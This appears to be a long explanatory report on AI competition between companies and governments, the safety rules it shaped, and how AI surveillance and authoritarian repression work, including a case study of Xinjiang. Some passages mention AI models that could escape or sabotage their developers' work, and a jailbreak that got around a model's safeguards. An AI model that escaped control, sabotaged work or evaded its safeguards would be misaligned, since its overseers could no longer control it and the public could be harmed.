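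Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. At the time of the report, the companies had not yet made that decision and were still holding the models back. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down "even when it costs us". Anthropic also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

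Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but the company can stay in the race because its engineers can still use the model to write code and do research. The model can also still escape or sabotage their work. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Keeping models internal for longer also means rivals see them later, which can make pacing break down in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

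## How rivalry between governments has changed safety rules

Employees who feel trapped in a race often want governments to step in. But governments compete too, and one that fears falling behind may weaken its rules for the same reason a company does. Since 2025 the United States has cut back federal AI safety rules, citing the need to lead in AI, and the European Union has delayed some of its own. China has kept adding rules, though its strictest ones are mainly about what chatbots may tell the public.

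### What Washington repealed and what it kept

President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which he made "global AI dominance" official policy and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind anything they had done under Biden's order that conflicted with that policy.

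*President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), a White House fact sheet on the new order, argues that Biden's requirements would stifle innovation and threaten American technological leadership. Neither the order nor the fact sheet names China. Both also object to "ideological bias" in AI, and Trump had already promised to repeal Biden's order, so he might well have done so without any foreign rival.

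By July 2025 the race had become the main argument. In the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), three of Trump's advisers wrote that the US had to win a race for global dominance in AI, as it had won the space race. They expected the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. Their recommendations included the following:

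- Agencies that pay for AI projects should look at a state's AI rules, and limit the money if those rules might make it less effective.
- The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, should review investigations it began under Biden and make sure they do not "unduly burden AI innovation".
- Diplomats should oppose burdensome international rules. The advisers complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape some international standards for face recognition and surveillance.

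But the plan also recommends some safety work, including research on how to understand and control AI systems, tests of frontier models for cyberattack and weapons risks, and enforceable screening of synthetic DNA orders from federally funded laboratories. The race is itself a reason for the tests, because America leads and its adversaries will soon have models with the same dangers. The advisers seem to have wanted safety rules where an enemy might exploit AI, but fewer rules on discrimination or misinformation.

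The US AI Safety Institute changed in a similar way. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also compare American AI with that of adversaries and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) read the new name as a shift from reducing long-term risks towards speed and global competitiveness.

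Practice changed less than the new name suggests. CAISI has voluntary agreements to test models for national security risks before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft have submitted models. However, Lutnick's announcement does not include loss of human control among its examples of risks. CAISI also defends American companies abroad, so it may be reluctant to publish findings that embarrass them.

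Attempts to override state laws have met more resistance. Opponents of state rules have used the threat from China as an argument, but it did not persuade the Republican Senate, which voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December, Trump signed an executive order on a national policy framework for AI, and the Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Pillsbury, another law firm, reported in June 2026 that members of both parties had drafted a bill to temporarily override some state laws. By then, California and New York had passed laws on frontier models.

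### When the government stepped in anyway

Models that can find and exploit software flaws made the Trump administration more willing to intervene. A draft order in May 2026 would have given the government up to 90 days with a new frontier model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some industry officials wanted 14 days. Trump postponed the signing, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other industry leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

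The White House order signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, allows 30 days. It covers only models whose cyber abilities pass a threshold that the National Security Agency sets. Developers can decline to take part, and the section on frontier models cannot be used to create a mandatory licence. The law firm Lewis Brisbois still called the order a notable departure for an administration that had consistently resisted such proposals.

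Ten days later, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press story, confirms the withdrawal and calls the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced AI.

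Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon without details of the security concern. The ban covered foreigners inside the US, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company disabled the models for every customer. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration of the method being used to find a few minor software flaws that were already known, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

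The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions by June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic objected mainly to the procedure. It thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent and fair process.

This case suggests that rivalry between states can strengthen safety rules as well as weaken them. A government that was avoiding mandatory licences forced a leading American company to withdraw its best products because foreigners might misuse them. But an export control is a crude safety rule, because it depends on who is using a model and does nothing to stop the model escaping from its developer's computers.

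In September Trump again cited China as a reason not to regulate AI. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he called efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy" and claimed that only China was happy about it. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that on September 26, just after a summit with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, he told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes" and should not combine its AI efforts with China's. His reason was that America was "leading by a lot".

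A large American lead is an odd reason for Trump to refuse to slow down, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model a country far ahead can be more cautious than one barely ahead. His argument makes more sense if the lead is fragile, or if a large lead is itself the goal. Altman drew the opposite conclusion from the same competition, writing that no amount of American competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". Three days after Trump's remarks, leading companies signed the voluntary White House Accord, so the president's rhetoric is an imperfect guide to his government's policy.

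### China's rules and the new interest in safety

China has had binding rules on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, since August 2023. Companies whose public services could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. Their systems must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that could subvert state power. These rules can delay a release, but much of that delay serves to protect the Communist Party. They also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so they don't cover the dangers of internal use.

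Chinese regulators also worry about competitiveness. Their first draft of the rules would have required companies to guarantee that training data was true and accurate. After objections from industry and academics, the final version asked companies to take effective steps to improve the data, and gave development and security equal weight.

Safety commitments in China began as voluntary promises, as they did in the West. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour and be more open about safety. Few then published much. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026, in which developers had published a safety report for only 3.6%.

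The leading Chinese companies did noticeably more that autumn:

- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with outside evaluations of extreme risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company.
- DeepSeek hired outside testers to find out if people could lose control of V4 Pro.
- Moonshot deliberately made Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable at cybersecurity tasks.
- Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages.
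- Alibaba added safeguards to its latest flagship and kept a more powerful version closed.

A company can lose customers by weakening a model's cyber abilities or staging its release, so these steps are more than a formality. Alibaba's decision is harder to interpret, because a closed model is also easier to charge for.

In September the Chinese government also published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists loss of control among the risks. Officials have since announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use. Thorbecke, a columnist who describes herself as a sceptic, finds the change believable because keeping machines under control is in the party's own interest, given the government's obsession with control.

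Safety has become more important in China since the summer, but it is too early to call it a priority. The evidence covers a few weeks and consists mostly of tests, reports and plans. Stronger evidence would be a Chinese company giving up a valuable lead because a safety test went badly, or the government forcing it to. Even so, American officials can no longer assume that, whatever the US does, China will ignore safety.

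### Why the European Union delayed parts of its AI Act

European officials feared that American and Chinese companies would leave Europe's behind. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those requirements were due to take effect in August 2026.

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying the EU's AI Act. The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, refused. In September Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank whose 2024 report had warned that Europe was losing ground economically, called for a pause on the Act's high-risk rules. In November the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as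 machinery. In 2026 the European Parliament and member governments accepted a delay.

The Commission gave two main reasons for the delay. Standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies needed to comply, and officials wanted to reduce costs and make European business more competitive. The missing standards would have justified some delay even if Europe had no rivals. The Commission did not postpone the Act's bans on certain surveillance uses, or the duties that had begun in August 2025 for companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The delay is therefore better evidence of Europe's fear of economic decline than of a race to build dangerous models.

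In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. This retreat drew less attention but may matter more for incentives. That same week, US Vice President JD Vance had attacked excessive regulation at a summit in Paris. Officially, the Commission withdrew the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement among lawmakers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, denied bowing to American pressure and said Europe wanted to be more competitive.

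### Chip export controls

Export controls are the most direct way one government tries to slow another's AI development. In October 2022 the US restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The chip limits at first covered only chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions for China with slower connections, and in October 2023 the US rewrote the limits so that slower connections no longer exempted a chip.

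The controls are meant to deny China computing power and to make the rest of the world depend on American technology, two aims that can conflict. Some officials want China to depend on American technology too. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which earlier limits had blocked, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The Commerce Department also let G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, saying this would promote "American AI dominance".

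Until recently, a Chinese lab could avoid the export controls by renting chips in a foreign data centre and using them over the internet, because nothing was exported to China. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

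If Moonshot is right, the controls can provide more time. Amodei wants to keep them for this reason, and thinks democracies should slow down only as far as they can without losing their lead. But the extra time helps safety only if someone uses it for safety work, and Trump has sought to protect the American lead by going faster.

Export controls may also worsen the rivalry they are supposed to manage, which could cancel out the safety gained from a longer lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, safety is 0.5. If the controls increase the lead to 0.3, safety rises to 0.75. But if they also make China fear an American victory more, and enmity rises to 0.6, safety falls back to 0.5. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much the controls have changed either quantity.

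Amodei also wrote that global pacing "will require cooperation with China". It is hard to ask a government for cooperation while trying to cut off its computing power, though the controls may give it more reason to bargain.

### The Chinese government's view

Chinese officials describe AI as a technology that should benefit everyone and that all countries have a right to develop. Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in 2023, opposes technological monopolies, unilateral coercive measures, and exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress. On this view, the export controls are a governance problem because they preserve one country's advantage in the name of safety and security.

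The Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei's September essay by calling for "open and inclusive" development. He warned that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would hamper global governance, according to Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told the newspaper that the effort to contain China was pushing safety and long-term risks aside in American policy. ABC News reported that the *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to the US, was milder and said the two countries increasingly needed to cooperate on AI.

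This position suits China, which would gain from an end to the controls. It also leaves out China's use of AI against its own citizens, which is much of what Amodei fears. But Xin's point about American priorities doesn't depend on China's motives, and Trump's remarks that September support it.

### Whether the US and China are in the same race

Some researchers think talk of a race is part of the danger. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of race rhetoric from the risks of an actual race and of someone winning it. They argued that even if no race exists, the rhetoric can make governments fearful, discourage cooperation and lead them to start one. They suggested presenting AI as a shared project for the common good.

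Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argued that military competition in AI is not an arms race. An arms race involves rapid, competitive growth in military power, and spending on military AI was too small to qualify. AI is also a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. Scharre still warned that countries could fall into a security dilemma, in which each one's attempt to protect itself makes the others feel less safe, and that they might cut corners on testing.

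In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese national push to reach superhuman AI first. This fits the Brookings account, in which China's first priority is wide adoption of AI. If he is right, the US could slow down at the frontier without handing China a victory, because China isn't pursuing one.

Even if China's government isn't racing to build AGI, its labs may be. DeepSeek's founder has made AGI the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that the company was working towards artificial superintelligence. Chinese labs are only months behind American ones. A cheap model built for wide adoption can also find software flaws or help design weapons, even if its developer isn't pursuing AGI.

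The critics' case was stronger when Chinese models were further behind. Beijing's aims still matter, because a government that isn't set on being first should be easier to persuade to accept limits. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, recently said that making recursive self-improvement safe would take international cooperation. Because that technology might decide the race, his comment shows that at least some Chinese developers are thinking about the same race as their American rivals, and about how to make it less dangerous.

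## How AI surveillance works, from collecting data to acting on it

Much AI surveillance runs on older and cheaper technology than the most capable models, which companies and governments are racing to build. Cameras, phones and payment systems already record a lot of what people do. AI makes those records more useful because it can search millions of images for one face, or read more messages than any police force could. AI surveillance has four steps: collecting data, identifying the people in it, analysing what they are doing, and acting on the results.

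### Collecting data

A government can gather data with its own equipment or order phone companies, banks and shops to hand over the data they hold, but every source has gaps.

| Source | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Street camera | Faces, clothes and movements, with the time and place | Masked, distant or badly lit faces |
| Number-plate reader | A plate, with the time and place | Who was driving |
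| Mobile phone network | A phone's rough location and the numbers it contacts | Anyone who leaves the phone at home |
| Messages | Text, pictures and voice recordings | Encrypted messages and conversations in person |
| Card and app payments | The buyer's account, the seller, the amount and the time | Cash |

End-to-end encryption probably leaves the largest gap in what a government can collect. It scrambles a message on the sender's phone so that only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. The company carrying the message can't read it, though it may still know who wrote to whom and when. The police can read a message by breaking into one of the phones, but doing this for everyone would be slow. A government that wants to read everyone's messages would more likely block encrypted apps or force companies to weaken them.

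### Identifying a face

A phone number or number plate leads to a name if somebody registered it. A face takes more work. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk about tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes three stages:

1. Software finds the face in the image and lines it up in a standard position.
2. A neural network turns the face into a list of numbers, called an embedding or template. Its developers have trained it on many photos so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists.
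3. The software compares this list with one from another photo and calculates a similarity score.

Developers keep their exact methods secret, but a common way to compare two lists is to multiply the numbers in matching positions and add up the results. Real lists often have hundreds of numbers, but these examples use two. The lists (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, so the faces are very similar. The lists (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) score 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

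The system's owner chooses a threshold, and the software reports a match when the score reaches it. With a threshold of 0.9, only the first pair would match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more of the people the owner is looking for. Each developer uses its own scale, and the score is not the probability that two photos show the same person. When Grother compared two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart, one company's algorithm gave a score of 6,804 and another's gave 0.41, and both were strong matches.

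To search a watchlist, the software usually compares a face with every person on it, so a longer list means more chances for a mistake. If the false match rate for one comparison is f and the list has N people, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ, which is close to N × f when N × f is small. Grother's example is a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and a false match rate of one in a million. An innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of matching someone on the list, so 10,000 visitors would produce about five false alerts a day if they all came on the same day. With some algorithms, false alerts stay roughly constant as the list grows.

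### How accurate face recognition is

The best face recognition software rarely fails when the photos are good. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed only 0.15% of the people it should have found in NIST's database searches. Grother put his own 2004 portrait into a database with 12 million other people. In this year's searches, algorithms ranked that portrait first even when given a 2014 photo showing him in full profile. For at least one other photo, the portrait did not appear among the first 50 candidates.

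Grother thinks a face recognition search will succeed every time if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the stored photo isn't too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and the image quality is good. Images from street cameras are often not good enough. Poor images cause false matches as well as misses. A face only 32 by 24 pixels can get a high score when compared with a stranger's photo.

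Age also affects accuracy, especially for people whose stored photo dates from childhood. In one NIST test, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI searched stored photos of 1.6 million people using photos taken at least ten years later. It failed to identify 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males first photographed in their early teens. Recognition worked best for people aged 30 to 60.

False match rates also vary widely between demographic groups. Grother gives these figures for a 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics, with the same threshold for everyone:

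| Country of birth, sex and age | False match rate per comparison |
|---|---|
| Polish men, 20 to 35 | About 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women, 20 or younger | About 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women, over 65 | About 1 in 72 |

Police seldom look for women over 65, so the most extreme figure may matter little in practice. But the rate for young Kenyan women is 80 times the rate for young Polish men. These figures come from one algorithm. Others vary less, though NIST found in 2019 that most of the algorithms it tested had some differences between groups.

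NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false match rates can differ between demographic groups even when every photo is good, possibly because developers trained the algorithm on too few faces from some groups. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates for Chinese faces, which fits this explanation. Missed matches depend more on photography. A camera operator can cause them by lighting dark skin badly or not adjusting the camera for a very tall person.

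The make-up of the watchlist can enlarge these differences. In an example from Grother, a database holds 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 within the smaller group and 1 in 10 million within the larger one, and nobody is matched to someone in the other group. If the police search the database for 1,000 innocent people from each group, they get about 200 false matches in the smaller group and 8 in the larger. If they add more people from the smaller group to the database, that group will face even more false matches.

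### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even a very accurate system can produce mostly false alerts if the people it is looking for are rare. Suppose cameras scan one million faces in a day, and ten of them belong to wanted people. The system finds nine of the ten and raises a false alert for 1 in every 10,000 other faces. The police get 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of the alerts are correct, even though the system handled 99.99% of the faces correctly.

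The rate of 1 in 10,000 in this example applies to each face scanned. If it applied to each comparison, a watchlist of ten people would produce about 1,000 false alerts a day, because the software compares every face with all ten.

A higher threshold would reduce false alerts but miss more of the wanted people. If it cut false alerts to 1 in 100,000 faces but found only seven of the ten wanted people, the police would get 7 true alerts and 10 false ones. The share of alerts that are correct also rises when more of the crowd is wanted. If the crowd included 1,000 wanted people instead of ten, the system at its original threshold would find 900 of them and still raise only about 100 false alerts. Face recognition is therefore better at finding people on a long list of protesters than at finding a handful of plotters, provided the per-face error rate stays low as the list grows.

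Officers can check an alert before they act on it, but people are bad at comparing photos of strangers. Grother says that algorithms are far better at it than people who are untrained, tired or short of time. Some police searches return a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight most similar faces, however low their scores. If the person in the photo isn't in the database, the officer has to reject all eight.

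Other evidence can expose a false match if officers look at it. US police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed the suspect was not pregnant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US linked to face recognition errors as of March 2026. The true number could be higher, and we can't calculate an error rate without knowing how many searches the police made.

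### Combining records and scoring people

Data fusion means linking records from separate sources, such as cameras, phones and banks, to one person. The records must share an identifier, such as a name, an identity number or a face. The practice is older than AI. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, kept a card index of who wrote to whom and added details from the police register of residents, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of Stasi documents.

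Fusion can remove many false alerts. Suppose the police in the example act on a face alert only if the wanted person's phone is also near the camera. If the phone is nearby for 90% of the true alerts and, by coincidence, for 1% of the false ones, about 8 true alerts and 1 false one remain. These percentages are made up, and the method works this well only if the two kinds of error are unrelated. It also misses a wanted person who leaves the phone at home.

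But linking records can make a mistake look more convincing. If a clerk enters a stranger's phone number in a wanted person's file, the stranger's movements, contacts and purchases all seem to belong to the suspect. An officer who sees matching records in several databases may not realise that they all depend on the same typing error.

Once the records are combined, software can give each person a risk score. It might add points for contact with a known dissident or a trip to a protest, or learn from past cases which patterns came before an arrest. Learned scores have a weakness, because arrest records reflect whom the police chose to pursue as well as who broke the law. If officers then watch high-scoring people more closely, they will find more of their offences, and the next version of the score will seem to confirm the first.

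Risk scores also have the rarity problem, probably to a greater degree than face recognition, because intentions are harder to detect than faces. Suppose 100 people in a city of one million are planning an illegal demonstration. A score that flags 90 of them and only 1% of everyone else would wrongly flag about 10,000 people.

### What it costs to read every message

Older software mostly searched messages for keywords. It could find "protest" but might miss a plan to "go for a walk on Sunday" if the organisers had agreed to use that phrase as code. A language model can follow an instruction such as "flag any attempt to organise a public gathering" and apply it in many languages, using earlier messages as context. It can also translate and summarise a person's conversations for an officer who doesn't have time to read them. It still makes mistakes, particularly with jokes and private codes.

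Language models charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. If one million people each send 200 messages a day, and a message averages 30 tokens, the total is:

1,000,000 × 200 × 30 = 6 billion tokens a day

At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, reading everything costs $6,000 a day, or 0.6 cents per person. Prices vary widely between models, and the daily cost would be $600 at a tenth of that price or $60,000 at ten times that price. Writing a 100-token summary for every person would add $500 a day at $5 per million tokens. At the $1 price, reading the messages of 16 million people, about the population of East Germany, would cost roughly $35 million a year. These figures exclude the cost of collecting the messages.

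Human readers would cost far more. *Staatssicherheit* (Münkel, 2015), a collection of essays on the Stasi, cites an internal Stasi thesis suggesting that one mail reader could get through about 800 items a day. At that rate, 200 million messages would need 250,000 readers, or one for every four people under surveillance. That estimate is too high, because a letter takes longer to read than a text message. But the messages contain about 4.5 billion words, and someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000, so reading them all would still take 37,500 people.

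A government can use AI for surveillance without winning the AI race. It can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, where the developer can't cut off access. Sorting messages probably doesn't require the best model available. Export controls might make the necessary chips scarcer and more expensive, but they can't take back a model that people have already downloaded.

### The labour that limited the Stasi

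Past police states had too few people to read everything. The Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees in October 1989, or one for every 180 inhabitants, while the Soviet KGB had about one for every 600. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports an estimate of 189,000 informers in 1989. According to *The Stasi*, about one in fifty East German adults worked for the organisation as an officer or informer in any given year of the 1970s and 1980s.

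According to Münkel's collection, from the 1960s only a fairly small part of the staff dealt with opponents, critical writers and churches, while mass surveillance and its paperwork needed more and more people. Staff growth slowed after 1983 because the state was short of money.

The mail department, for example, had officers in postal uniforms who worked in hidden rooms at the main sorting offices and picked out letters by address, handwriting or appearance. Others steamed the letters open, copied them and resealed them, usually within 12 hours. The department had 2,192 officers in October 1989. Even if each had read 800 items a day, a rate that probably no one could keep up, according to Münkel's collection, they would have read fewer than 1% of the messages in the example above.

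By the late 1980s the Stasi could have tapped up to 4,000 domestic phone calls at once, but it had far too few people to evaluate them, so it tapped only particular people or numbers. Transcription software and a language model that reads the transcripts could remove much of this limit, which is why Anthropic expects AI to reduce the number of people needed for repression.

AI would not easily replace informers. An informer could report what people said in a kitchen or at a church meeting and influence a group from inside. Phones and microphones can pick up some of those conversations, but people who know this can meet without their phones.

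### Acting on the results

Officials can use an alert to stop someone in the street, question them, refuse them a passport or arrest them. Computers can carry out some penalties without an officer, for example by cancelling a train ticket or freezing a bank account. This saves labour but removes a chance for somebody to notice a mistake. Even when people are involved, they don't always catch mistakes. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and its system produced thousands of false matches. The Federation of American Scientists describes how staff confronted innocent customers and searched an 11-year-old girl.

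Automated analysis can also create more work for the officers who follow it up. If a language model wrongly flags just 0.1% of the 200 million messages, it produces 200,000 false alerts a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 2,100 officers working eight-hour days. That is almost as many as worked in the Stasi's whole mail department, for a population one-sixteenth the size of East Germany's. A second model could check the alerts first, but it would also discard some of the real ones.

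A government can rely less on arrests if it punishes people in less visible ways. In the 1970s and 1980s the Stasi increasingly used what it called *Zersetzung* ("decomposition") against its opponents, spreading rumours to ruin their reputations and arranging failures at work to destroy their confidence. A language model could write the rumours, but someone at the workplace would still have to arrange the failures, for example by blocking a promotion.

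Officers must also be willing to act. The Stasi's staff were heavily armed in 1989, but they did not resist when protesters occupied their offices.

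## How authoritarian governments use AI against their own people

The best evidence of how a government has used these methods comes from Xinjiang, a region in north-west China where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. Leaked software and internal bulletins show what data officials collected there, whom they flagged and what they did next. Evidence about most other systems, such as purchase contracts and company brochures, is weaker because it shows what a government wanted or a seller claimed, but not how the government used the system.

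### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

In late 2016 the Chinese government began detaining Turkic Muslims on a mass scale, eventually holding up to a million in "political education" camps. A state-owned military contractor built the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, one of the main surveillance systems used in this campaign. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) draws on a security company's reverse engineering of the phone app that officials used with the platform.

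The platform combined records from cameras, checkpoints, electricity meters, petrol stations, parcel deliveries and devices that detect nearby phones. Officials added what they learned on home visits, including people's height, blood type and religious practice. The platform linked everything to each person's national identity number.

The app listed 36 types of people who deserved special attention. A few had some connection to violence, such as relatives of people who had blown themselves up. Many others had done something ordinary:

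- stopped using a smartphone
- avoided the neighbours and seldom used the front door
- collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm"
- used an unusual amount of electricity
- drove a car registered to someone else

Officials also recorded whether people used any of 51 internet tools they considered suspicious, including WhatsApp. When the platform flagged somebody, it sent an official an "investigative mission" to question the person and report back.

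Much of this needed little AI. Human Rights Watch found that most of the platform seemed to run on simple rules, such as "if the driver is not the car's registered owner, investigate", though it could not see the central system, which may have been more sophisticated. It first reported that the app used face recognition from the company Face++, but later issued a correction saying that the code did not work. The platform also needed a lot of labour. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents, and one official described colleagues whose eyes were red from keeping up with the work the platform created.

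The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), an internal document leaked in 2019, reports that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them (64%) to "education and training", the official name for the camps, and criminally detained only 706 (3%).

The bulletin admitted that the data had problems. Some of the people flagged had moved away, some had phones registered in other names, and some were dead but other people were using their documents. But the bulletin told officials to treat anyone who was hard to check as a "risk within risks", so a mistake in the records could become grounds for suspicion. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, adds that early versions of the platform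 wrongly classified some people as high risk, and that police had orders to follow it without question.

The Chinese government called the leaked documents fabrications and said in 2019 that everyone in the camps had "graduated". Human Rights Watch later examined a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture whom the platform had flagged. Only about a tenth were detained on grounds of terrorism or extremism. The evidence that the platform helped officials choose people for detention is strong, but it mostly dates from 2016 to 2018, and outsiders know much less about how the platform works now.

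### The social credit score that does not exist

China's "social credit" is a loose name for several separate systems, including regulators' records on companies, court blacklists and local experiments. China does not give every citizen a single score that rises with good behaviour and falls with bad. Vincent Brussee of MERICS, a German research institute, concluded in 2022 that the system dealt mainly with businesses and used little advanced technology.

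The idea of a national score probably came from mixing up the scores some cities gave residents with Sesame Credit, a private score from the company Ant. Neither covered the whole country. In Rongcheng, one of those cities, people started with 1,000 points and could gain more by volunteering or lose some for traffic offences. Sesame Credit was more like a mixture of a credit rating and a loyalty scheme.

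China's courts keep a national blacklist of people who have not obeyed a judgment, usually by failing to pay a debt. People on it can't buy plane or high-speed train tickets, and by the end of 2018 the authorities had blocked about 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets. The blacklist can also hurt critics. For example, a court put the investigative journalist Liu Hu on it after he lost a defamation case. But police databases like Xinjiang's threaten dissidents more directly, and they don't depend on a credit score.

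### Newer AI in Chinese policing and courts

Since 2023, Chinese police, prosecutors and prisons have added language models to their older systems. Ryan and colleagues documented this using tenders, police announcements and state media. They warn that officials and suppliers have reasons to exaggerate, and that some of the claimed abilities may be little more than marketing.

The strongest evidence concerns Shanghai's "206 System", which the company iFlyTek built to manage criminal cases. Two academics with inside access confirmed that decisions about arrest and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants the system's recommendation but not how it was produced. Shanghai prosecutors also use a newer system that can recommend sentences. According to an official description, a prosecutor who wants to be more lenient than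 the model must explain why and get approval, which makes it easier to follow the model's recommendation.

Other claims come only from the agencies themselves. In 2020 a police newspaper said that Hangzhou's system recognised a fugitive in the street and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. In 2025 police in Weiyuan County said their platform, which uses DeepSeek's model, could analyse suspects' movements, and Fujian's prison service said it was using DeepSeek to build profiles that predict how prisoners will behave. A 2023 tender for a town in Shanghai specified software that would "monitor crowd gatherings in real time and trigger alarms". The tender shows that local officials wanted to detect crowds, but not that the software worked or that police used it against a protest.

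### What AI companies have seen

OpenAI can find evidence of AI-assisted surveillance in what people type into ChatGPT. In October 2025 it said it had banned a user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who wanted help writing a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would have tracked the travel of people the authorities considered dangerous. Another user asked for promotional material for a tool to scan foreign social media for political and religious content. OpenAI could not confirm that any government agency used the tool.

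OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a later case that went beyond proposals. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on the operation's own computers.

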